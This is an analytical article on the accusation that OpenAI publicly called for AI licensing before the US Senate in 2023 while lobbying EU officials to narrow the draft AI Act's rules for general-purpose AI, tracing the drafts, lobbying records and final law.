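# Criticism of OpenAI for calling for AI regulation in public while lobbying to narrow it in the EU

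## OpenAI's licensing proposal and the EU's draft AI law

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that he favoured licences for powerful AI models. A month later, TIME magazine published documents in which the company had privately asked EU officials to narrow their draft AI law. Campaign groups, academics and journalists have since accused OpenAI of publicly calling for regulation while privately lobbying to weaken it.

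Judging that accusation takes care because the Senate and the EU were discussing different kinds of rules. Altman talked mostly about licences for future models more powerful than those then on sale. The EU draft dealt with products and sorted them mainly by how people would use them.

### The draft AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023) describes its four levels of risk. The draft banned a handful of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It permitted "high-risk" systems but attached heavy duties to them. Chatbots and deepfake generators counted as "limited risk" and carried only light transparency duties (roughly, telling people that they are dealing with a machine). The draft imposed no duties on any other systems.

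A system could be classed as high-risk if it was a safety component in a product such as a car, a lift or a medical device. It could also be classed as high-risk if it was used in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. Software that screens job applicants, for instance, fell under employment.

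The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it) had to manage its risks, test it, control the quality of the training data, build in human oversight and protect it against cyberattack. Before selling the system, the provider also had to complete a "conformity assessment" and enter the system in an EU database. For most Annex III systems, the provider would do the assessment itself, and only biometric identification needed an outside body. The maximum fine was €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU's New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* justifies the design as proportionate, with real burdens only where a system is likely to pose a high risk to safety or fundamental rights.

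A great deal therefore depended on a system's "intended purpose". *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces that phrase to EU product-safety law, where the same object can face different rules depending on what its maker sells it for. One of the paper's examples is geotextile, a permeable fabric that has to meet one standard for use under a road and another for use in a dam. The draft AI Act took a system's purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That works for a tool that sorts CVs, but not for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. GPT-3 had no intended purpose, and a customer could use it to write poems or to sort CVs.

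GPT-3 is an example of general-purpose AI, a model or system that can serve many uses. The Commission's draft had no specific provisions for such AI, as Madiega pointed out in *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (March 2023). Scientists were warning of a loophole, because the law would cover particular applications but not the model underneath. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made the gap hard to ignore. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

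Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*, found that proposals for fixing the Act's treatment of general-purpose AI ranged from leaving it out altogether to giving it a status of its own. Academics cited by Madiega also disagreed. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested a separate risk category for general-purpose systems, while Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the Act to focus on specific high-risk applications. OpenAI had a commercial reason to oppose treating a whole model as high-risk, but a person with no such reason could oppose it too, so the position on its own is weak evidence of bad faith.

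The Commission could not settle the question alone. After it proposes a law, the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out their own version. The two have equal power, and both must approve the law. *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023) explains that in the Parliament, a committee report is followed by a vote of the full chamber and then by negotiations with the Council. In these negotiations, called the "trilogue", the Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet in private to agree on a single text. A company that wants a clause changed can lobby Commission officials, national governments and members of the Parliament, and can lobby them all again during the trilogue.

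The Council had its version in December 2022, by the dates that Madiega (2024) gives, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Altman's Senate appearance fell between the two. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, members of the Parliament had already settled on extra requirements that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would have to meet before reaching the market, and they expected a committee vote on 11 May, five days before Altman testified. OpenAI had by then sent EU officials its own suggestions, in a seven-page White Paper of September 2022. (The Act that the EU finally adopted in 2024 does have separate rules for general-purpose models.)

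### What Altman told the Senate

The hearing took place on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a rush transcript the same day, so the wording may contain errors. In it, Senator Dick Durbin says he can't recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them".

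In the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation of AI essential but worded the proposal cautiously, writing that the government "should consider" licensing or registration requirements for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", together with incentives to comply. Altman wrote that companies working on the most powerful models should have both internal and outside testers test them before release, and should publish the results. Many parties should help develop the detailed standards, through a process flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Altman also wanted policymakers to consider how licensing could work across borders.

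In his written advice, Altman recommended "licensing or registration", so a government could have followed it by requiring registration alone. Registration may involve no more than telling the state what you are doing, while a licence is a permission that the state can refuse.

Altman kept the same tone in his opening statement, saying the government "might consider" licensing and testing, but he went further under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be licences, an agency to issue them and a power to take them away, and Altman agreed each time. Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman first proposed setting up an agency to license every project "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw a licence. He would also write safety standards for dangerous capabilities, with specific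 tests a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts, in addition to whatever the company and the agency did.

Unlike the written recommendations, Altman's answer to Kennedy did not include registration or the word "consider". The written recommendations contain no new agency and no power to revoke licenses, and they mention external testing and validation but not compulsory independent audits. Some of the extra firmness came from the senators, since Graham had already asked Altman leading questions about the agency and the power of revocation. But Kennedy's question was open-ended, and Altman chose to put a licensing agency first, so people who later quoted him as having asked for one were correct.

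Altman narrowed the proposal in other answers. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a licensing scheme could cover so vast a field. Altman replied that the scheme was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level ability), which might be a long way off, and was unnecessary for what models could do at the time. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing would be. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to define the threshold by capabilities. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman named the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people.

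Persuasion is an odd criterion if the licensing scheme is meant to leave existing models alone. Earlier in the same hearing, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. By that measure, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was arguably near the threshold already. Altman was answering off the cuff, as he acknowledged, but the whole proposal depends on where the threshold sits, and the hearing left that undefined.

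Altman took no position on the EU draft in his written or spoken testimony, so the testimony can't directly contradict anything OpenAI asked for in Brussels. Any conflict would be between the kind of regulation Altman endorsed and the kind the company wanted to limit.

### Regulating the model or regulating the use

Montgomery argued for what IBM calls "precision regulation", which sets rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. She told Senator Chris Coons that the EU's draft law was very consistent with this approach. She also resisted Graham's call for a new agency.

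Suppose OpenAI sells access to a chatbot model, and a software firm uses it to build a hiring tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Under the 2021 EU draft, the hiring tool is high-risk because employment is on the Annex III list. The software firm is the tool's provider and has to do the testing, paperwork and conformity assessment. The employer is the "deployer" (the draft said "user") and has some duties too. OpenAI has to give the public the notice required for its chatbot, but it has no duties for the underlying model unless lawmakers add a rule.

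Altman's scheme would regulate models by what they can do. OpenAI would need a licence only for a model above the threshold, and would have to show, for example, that it won't help anyone make a biological weapon. Whether or not the model needed a licence, the hiring tool could reject every applicant over fifty and the licensing agency would have no reason to step in. By contrast, a purely use-based law would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen, as long as nobody marketed it for a purpose on the list. Hirono made a milder version of this objection to Montgomery. The same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at the declared use will miss a lot.

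A company could consistently want strict licences for future models and light duties for current ones. But a licence that exempted existing models would have placed no burden on OpenAI in 2023, while an EU rule that classed general-purpose models as high-risk would, once in force, have applied to the kind of product OpenAI was already selling. This difference supports the accusation more strongly than any conflict between Altman's statements and the company's.

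### Regulatory capture and the smaller rivals

A second suspicion is that the licensing proposal is itself an attempt at regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The simplest version of the argument is that tests, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million. A big company can absorb that cost, but a start-up may not be able to. A licensing law would therefore protect the companies that are already ahead, and one of them might ask for it for that reason.

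When Senator Peter Welch asked at the hearing what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture and described rules that look like action while "we just keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that rules can help "the big guys get bigger". Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and that he would rather let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

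Marcus had told Kennedy that he wanted a safety review before any wide release, modelled on drug approval, and a nimble agency with the power to recall products, so he was not arguing against licences. He also vouched for Altman's sincerity about the dangers. The argument about regulatory capture is compatible with that sincerity, because a licensing law can shut out competitors whether or not its sponsors want it to.

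OpenAI replied that licensing should apply only above a capability threshold. Altman told Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google" and the few others in the lead, and that smaller start-ups and open-source projects should not carry a burden only a company like OpenAI could handle. He added that small models can still do great harm and would need some rules. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) reported the next day that several senators liked licensing on these terms. On 22 May, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority to inspect and audit the most powerful projects. They said companies and open-source developers below "a significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like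 licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies.

Six days earlier, Altman had supported a broader role for audits. When Blumenthal suggested independent scorecards for the accuracy of AI models, Altman called the idea great and said independent audits were very important, without mentioning a threshold.

The threshold is a pretty good answer to the worry about small companies. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, or trains a modest one of its own, would not need a licence. As Altman told Senator Cory Booker, few companies can afford to train the most advanced models anyway, and a licence may add little to that expense. The answer is weaker for a company about to catch up with an incumbent, which is the rival that matters most to it. That company would reach the threshold with less money and fewer lawyers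 than OpenAI, and would have to meet standards that OpenAI had probably helped to write. An open-source developer in that position would have a further problem if the agency withdrew its licence, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is set and who can change it. OpenAI has continued to give the same kind of assurance, and in a later statement on US policy asked for a federal framework that would address the risks of the most advanced models without "entrenching incumbents".

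## What OpenAI asked EU officials to change, June 2022 to June 2023

OpenAI staff first met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Most of what is publicly known about the meeting comes from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), the TIME article that started the controversy. Perrigo obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through a freedom of information request. According to that record, the three employees wanted the Commission to clarify its risk categories, asked how they could help, and worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

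A change to the draft AI Act in May 2022 gave OpenAI a new reason to worry. The Council of the EU's working text had contained a clause, Article 52a, under which selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring that system under the Act. Whoever put the system to a regulated use was responsible. France then held the Council's presidency, which rotates among member states and drafts the compromise texts. Its *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted the clause and added three articles, 4a to 4c, that placed duties on the developers of general-purpose systems.

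An anonymous Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared "overregulation". The source added that the staff had not explicitly asked for lighter rules or explained what good rules would look like. OpenAI did explain that in the White Paper it sent to Commission and Council officials in September.

### The exemption for general-purpose systems

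The White Paper contains four main requests. The first is about Articles 4b and 4c, in the version the Council of the EU circulated in mid-June. Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" in a high-risk way, which covers almost any capable language model. The provider had to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make the system accurate and secure. It also had to assess its own conformity and keep the documents available to national authorities for ten years.

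These duties were heavy but lighter than those for an ordinary high-risk system, because they did not include the articles on record-keeping and human oversight. Perrigo listed human oversight among the requirements of a high-risk label, which is correct for the full high-risk category but overstates what this draft would have required of OpenAI.

Article 4c(1) exempted a provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. Under paragraph 2, the exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Paragraph 3 required providers to act when they learned of significant trends of misuse.

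OpenAI thought it qualified under paragraph 1 but feared that paragraph 2 would bring in all its general-purpose systems anyway. A company could lose the exemption by studying how people might abuse its model, because the findings would give it "sufficient reasons" under paragraph 2, and could keep the exemption by never looking. OpenAI therefore proposed deleting paragraph 2. Under its proposal, a provider would be exempt if it excluded high-risk uses, "performs periodic assessments to understand the possibility of misuse" and "implements reasonable mitigation measures to address those risks".

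GPT-3 could be used to build a tool that decides which job applicants are eligible, so Article 4b of the Council's draft applies to it. OpenAI bans that use, which suggests that the exemption in paragraph 1 applies. But OpenAI knows that customers may break its rules, and in the White Paper it described its continuing review of possible misuse. On OpenAI's reading, paragraph 2 therefore cancels the exemption, and the company must meet the Article 4b requirements for GPT-3 even if nobody ever builds such a tool.

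Under OpenAI's wording, the ban, the periodic assessments and some reasonable countermeasures would keep GPT-3 exempt, even after the software firm had broken the rules. That firm would be the provider of a high-risk hiring tool under both texts.

The incentive problem was real, and a lawmaker with no stake in OpenAI could have wanted to fix it. But OpenAI's proposed fix was generous to providers. It dropped the good-faith requirement and left "reasonable" undefined. The exemption also covered all of Article 4b, so an exempt provider would not have had to keep the technical documentation a regulator would need to check its claims.

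OpenAI's own practice may also have fallen short of the first condition, which was to exclude "any" high-risk uses. Elsewhere in the White Paper, OpenAI wrote that it generally disallowed "most" uses that the Act deemed high-risk, and that it gave applications in fields such as law, medicine and finance extra scrutiny. The Czech presidency, which followed the French one, changed "any" to "all" in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September.

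### Generated content, safety updates, hiring and exams

Second, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment in the Parliament's draft report of April 2022. The amendment would have added to Annex III any system generating text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", along with deceptive audio and video of real people. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E were theoretically capable of such output and might therefore count as inherently high-risk. It wanted lawmakers to rely instead on Article 52, the Act's transparency clause, amending it if necessary. Providers could, for example, watermark content or keep the ability to confirm that their system had made it.

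OpenAI's objection was reasonable, because any good language model can write a convincing paragraph, so a clause covering all such text would cover every good model. Its accompanying claim that, with its safeguards, the output of GPT-3 and DALL·E "does not mislead people" was weaker. For text, that depended on customers following a rule to disclose the use of AI. The only tool OpenAI described for verifying origin was for DALL·E's images.

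The third request was about updates. A high-risk system needed a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification", which included any change affecting its compliance with the Act. OpenAI releases models with tight restrictions and adjusts them as it learns how people use them, and it feared that a fix for something like a new kind of hate speech would have to wait for an assessment. It asked for an exception for safety changes that nobody could reasonably expect to do harm. If a change later proved harmful, the provider would have to undo it and complete a new assessment before trying again.

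Perrigo described this as a way to avoid a potentially lengthy assessment "by E.U. officials", although providers would have assessed most Annex III systems themselves. He also did not mention the duty to undo a harmful change. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the rule might apply only to applications that it or its customers built, and not to OpenAI as a supplier of general-purpose systems. The Council's June draft already exempted systems that keep learning after release, if the provider had planned and assessed the changes beforehand. OpenAI wanted to exempt unplanned changes as well, and the provider would initially decide which of them were safe.

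Fourth, OpenAI asked officials to narrow the employment and education entries in Annex III. The employment entry covered systems for "recruitment or selection", including advertising vacancies, and the education entry covered systems for assessing students. OpenAI had a customer that used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and it thought teachers and examiners could use its models to draft test questions. In both cases a person would edit the result. OpenAI proposed limiting the employment entry to systems that "make decisions" about people's suitability for a job, promotion or dismissal, or that monitor and evaluate them at work.

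These examples are fairly harmless, but OpenAI's proposed clause was narrower than its explanation. There, OpenAI agreed that a system "relied on as a primary input" for employment decisions should be high-risk, yet it left those words out of the clause. The clause still mentioned screening applications and evaluating candidates, but a company selling software that scores applicants could have argued that the software was not high-risk because the human recruiter makes the decision.

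OpenAI expected new high-risk uses to emerge, and in its White Paper it also supported a fast procedure for adding them to Annex III. Perrigo's article leaves this out, although TIME published the White Paper in full beside it. OpenAI wanted removals to be just as easy, and welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission delete entries. A new entry would mostly burden the firms that build products for that use, so OpenAI had little to lose by supporting additions. Still, its support shows that it accepted the high-risk category and was arguing about what belonged in it.

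### What a model's developer can know about its use

The best argument for OpenAI's position is that the developer of a model often cannot tell what other companies will do with the model. The US government made this argument to the EU in October 2022, in an unofficial paper excerpted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). It warned that suppliers of general-purpose AI "may have limited visibility" of later uses, so the Act's risk-management duties would be very burdensome for them and in some cases impossible to meet. For instance, to assess the risk of a hiring tool, you need to know which applicants it ranks and what the employer does with the ranking.

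The argument fits OpenAI in 2022 less well than it fits a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online interface that it controlled, and it boasted in the White Paper that this let it review sign-ups, build in technical oversight and stop repeated abuse. Some of the duties in Article 4b also hardly depend on knowing the customer. The developer knows what data it trained the model on and how it tested it, while a small firm building on GPT-3 can only find out by asking. Limited visibility is a better reason to divide the duties between the two companies than to exempt the developer from all of them.

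### Altman's remarks in London

OpenAI met the Commission again on 31 March 2023 to demonstrate ChatGPT's safety features. According to the Commission's record, an OpenAI employee said that "learning by operating", meaning releasing a model and adjusting it based on how the public uses it, was very important. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct the model to refuse to explain, for example, how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had got round such refusals with carefully worded prompts. The parts of the record he quotes don't include a request to change the Act.

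The dispute became public on 24 May, eight days after Altman's Senate testimony. According to Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023), Altman told journalists at University College London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", because "there are technical limits to what's possible". He also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the details mattered. Altman told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard "it's going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

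Altman does not name an article of the draft in any of these reports. Perrigo wrote that Altman's scepticism centred on the "high risk" designation, which might cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) quotes him as also suggesting "changing the definition of general-purpose AI systems". So he was apparently repeating the main complaint in the White Paper.

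By then there were two drafts of the law. The Council's draft still applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, once the Commission had worked out how to apply them. Members of the Parliament had agreed on a different draft earlier in May. In the version that the full chamber adopted on 14 June, general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. According to Perrigo's June article, the Parliament instead wanted to require providers of "foundation models", its term for powerful models trained on large quantities of data, to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Altman's objection therefore fits the Council's text much better than the Parliament's. If he meant the Parliament's, he was objecting to considerably lighter duties than "high risk" suggests.

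Some replies assumed he meant the Parliament's version. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, defended its copyright rule and saw no reason for a company to "shy away from transparency", Mukherjee and Coulter reported in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, tweeted on 25 May that "there is no point in attempting blackmail", according to AFP. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak said that systems unable to meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety were not fit for the European market.

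Altman tweeted on 26 May that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. "Blackmail" was too strong a word for his original remark, which was conditional and came with a promise to try to comply. Any company that cannot obey a law has to leave the place where it applies. But Altman made the remark while legislators were still writing the law, on a tour where he was discussing it with European leaders, so they had good reason to hear it as pressure.

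### TIME's report and the replies

TIME published its report on 20 June, six days after the Parliament's vote. Perrigo contrasted Altman's calls for global regulation with OpenAI's previously unreported lobbying, and asked two campaigners to review the White Paper.

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said that OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used the public benefits of AI to "mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the company's position as "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasts about its safety measures but rejects proposals to make them a legal minimum.

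Leufer's criticism is fair for most of the White Paper but not quite for the first request. OpenAI did offer to write misuse assessments and countermeasures into the law, but in exchange for an exemption, and it did not propose that anyone check them.

OpenAI replied that it had commented "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. It also told TIME that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. It is plausible that policymakers asked for comments, given the Commission source's complaint that OpenAI had not said what good regulation should look like. But such a request would not explain why the company asked for these particular changes.

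### How far OpenAI got its way

"They got what they asked for," Chander told TIME. Perrigo wrote that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text" of the law, although the law had no final text yet. The Parliament had adopted its negotiating position, and in December 2023 negotiators were still working from that and the Council's version. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the two side by side.

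The Council of the EU rejected OpenAI's first request. Its agreed position, the *General approach* (2022), keeps paragraph 2 of Article 4c word for word, as well as the stricter "all high-risk uses". But the Council postponed the duties in Article 4b until the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI in further legislation, due within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The delay helped OpenAI, but the company had not asked for it in the White Paper. The Czech presidency based the change on comments that member states had submitted by 2 September.

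OpenAI got more of what it asked for from the Parliament, which dropped the clause on generated text and any suggestion that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Perrigo does not say whether the request about safety updates succeeded.

On hiring and exams, Leufer told TIME that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", because it exempted systems that merely aid a human decision. The Czech presidency had already proposed in July 2022 to consider whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to a human decision, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. OpenAI cited another part of the July proposals in its White Paper, so it was probably supporting a change already under way. Leufer may have been thinking of the Parliament's later version, which would count an Annex III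 system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics*.

Even where OpenAI got what it wanted, bigger lobbies had been asking for the same or more. Perrigo noted that Google and Microsoft had argued for putting the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. In the same month as the White Paper, ten industry associations led by the software trade group BSA (2022) issued a joint statement urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI altogether. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), the German digital association Bitkom also opposed covering general-purpose AI. OpenAI's request was milder, since the company accepted Articles 4a to 4c and tried to widen the exemption.

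In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, described a "fierce Big Tech lobbying offensive" on general-purpose AI in its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine*. The group named Google and Microsoft as leading developers of such systems and said the campaign had got the issue postponed. The report came out four months before anyone reported OpenAI's part in the lobbying. Because so many organisations were lobbying for similar changes, these documents don't show how much difference OpenAI made.

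### Whether the two positions conflict

The White Paper came eight months before Altman's testimony and predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have changed its mind in between. OpenAI hinted at this in its statement to TIME, noting that it had since spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. But Altman's remarks in London show no change of mind on high-risk status. He made the same objection to the EU draft a week after asking senators for a licensing agency.

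That objection does not contradict the licensing proposal, which Altman meant for models more powerful than GPT-3. The objection was also no longer private when TIME revealed the White Paper, because Altman had been criticising the draft in front of reporters for almost four weeks.

The two positions are harder to reconcile on independent audits, which Altman had endorsed in the Senate without limiting them to future models. Article 4b required only a self-assessment by the provider, and OpenAI sought a wider exemption even from that.

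OpenAI's statements about deception are also hard to reconcile. In 2022 it told the EU that its systems' output did not mislead people, and it opposed a high-risk label for text that passes as human. At the Senate hearing, Altman named manipulation as one of his greatest concerns. GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference. But in London eight days after the hearing, Altman played down the danger, saying that disinformation written with GPT-4 was "not going to do much" unless somebody spread it.

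## From the final AI Act talks to the Code of Practice, June 2023 to August 2025

After the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the trilogue on the AI Act began, and companies turned to the officials and governments who would settle the final text. Campaigners in Brussels accused the leading companies of regulatory capture, saying they had far better access to lawmakers than anyone else and used it to get weaker rules. At Altman's Senate hearing, the concern about capture had instead been that a licensing law would protect the leading companies by burdening small ones.

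A company could be guilty of both seeking heavy rules to protect itself from rivals and using its access to weaken the law. It could support licences for models that nobody has built yet while lobbying to lighten the duties on the models it sells now, or use its access to shape a licence that it can easily meet and others can't. But a single act of lobbying is rarely evidence for both charges, because a company that wants protection from rivals gains from heavier rules, not lighter ones. If OpenAI got lawmakers to drop a duty that applied to every developer, it made things easier for its rivals too.

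### Who met whom in 2023

The main figures on access come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023. Members of the Parliament register their meetings with lobbyists, and the group used a copy of the register made by the data project Parltrack on 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and it categorized the lobbyists using public information.

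The group found 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies or trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022, and about one in ten was with civil society. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings, and OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven. The imbalance was larger at the Commission, where 84 of senior officials' 97 meetings on AI were with industry, twelve were with civil society and one was with academics.

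Four of OpenAI's seven meetings took place in March 2023. That month, the two members leading the Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. OpenAI had objected to a similar idea in its White Paper, so the timing suggests the meetings were linked to the proposal, but OpenAI also released GPT-4 that month and may have wanted to present it. The Parliament later dropped the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to the lobbying, but it also quotes Axel Voss, a centre-right member who thought the proposal would label many harmless activities as high-risk, so some members may have needed little persuading.

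Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green member who criticised Altman's remarks in London, gave the group one of the few accounts of what OpenAI said in these meetings. According to her, the company presented ChatGPT's capabilities and assured her that it did "all they could to ensure safe AI", but also called for "flexibility". That sounds like the White Paper, where OpenAI described its own precautions at length and asked for looser legal duties. However, this is one politician's recollection, and "flexibility" is vague. She recalled a more specific position from Microsoft's ethics team, which wanted voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones.

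Meeting counts show who got meetings, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. A law that regulates companies will also naturally draw more meetings with companies than with charities. The "industry" category combines firms with opposing interests, since a company that builds hiring software on GPT-4 may well want OpenAI to carry more of the legal duties. The figures could either overstate or understate OpenAI's influence. Its seven meetings out of 277 are a small share, but the count leaves out Altman's own meetings with European leaders, which probably mattered more.

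### The trilogue papers

The position papers that companies sent to member states during the trilogue are the more revealing part of the study. Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained documents from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests, quotes papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta but none from OpenAI.

In September 2023, Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table of the three institutions' drafts, with its own wording in the column normally used for the negotiators' agreement.

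Microsoft also seems to have known what was happening in the closed talks. In a paper dated 13 October, it argued for rules on "only the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for such models. This is better evidence of privileged access than how often it met officials, but it concerns Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and sold products built on its models, so OpenAI stood to gain from much of this lobbying. But Microsoft's requests were not necessarily OpenAI's, and the two companies had taken different positions on at least one point. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that the Act's transparency clause could deal with machine-written text, while Microsoft wanted transparency duties to apply only to images, audio and video.

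Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, nonetheless made the charge against the whole industry, writing in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that tech companies had publicly called for regulation while privately they "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models". "Any form" overstates even Google's resistance, since its September paper accepted rules for some models. The study offers no trilogue document to support the claim about OpenAI, which had told TIME that it favoured a separate category for foundation models.

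### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

The strongest opposition to rules for foundation models in late 2023 came from European governments. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up founded in May 2023 that raised €105 million within four weeks. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led its EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". Germany, which had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, moved towards the French position. By November, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

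On the day of the December talks, Corporate Europe Observatory called this turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying" in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*. The group's own research supports a more mixed explanation. American companies did lobby the member states, and Mistral had American ties, including an investment from the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. But France and Germany also wanted AI industries of their own, and start-ups at home were telling them that the law would prevent this.

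Mistral's campaign fits the older argument that regulation burdens newcomers most. If OpenAI wanted the AI Act as a barrier against such companies, it had a motive to defend the duties Mistral was fighting. OpenAI's support for a foundation-model category is consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with preferring almost any alternative to being classified as high-risk.

### What the adopted Act requires of general-purpose models

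Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. It gives general-purpose models their own set of duties, which Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, summarise for American policymakers. Every provider has to

- write technical documentation, covering training and testing, for the authorities;
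- give companies that build on the model the information they need to comply with the Act themselves;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content used for training.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties under certain conditions. Further duties apply, with no open-source exception, to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). According to the Commission, GPT-4 was over this threshold. The Commission can also add other models to the group. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks,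 report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the adopted Act, a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it that way, which is what OpenAI had wanted most since 2022. The Act does not include the exemption OpenAI had proposed for providers that ban high-risk uses and take reasonable steps against misuse, so OpenAI has to document its model even if it bans those uses. In the earlier example of a hiring tool, the software firm is still the provider of a high-risk system, but OpenAI now has to give it information about the underlying model. This division of work answers the complaint that a developer can't see what its customers do.

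The duties for systemic risk closely resemble what Altman described to the Senate. They apply above a threshold, initially measured in computing power, and centre on testing for dangerous capabilities. But the Act requires providers to notify the Commission's AI Office, not to obtain a licence. It also covered a model that OpenAI was already selling, whereas Altman had told senators that existing models' capabilities did not require a licensing scheme.

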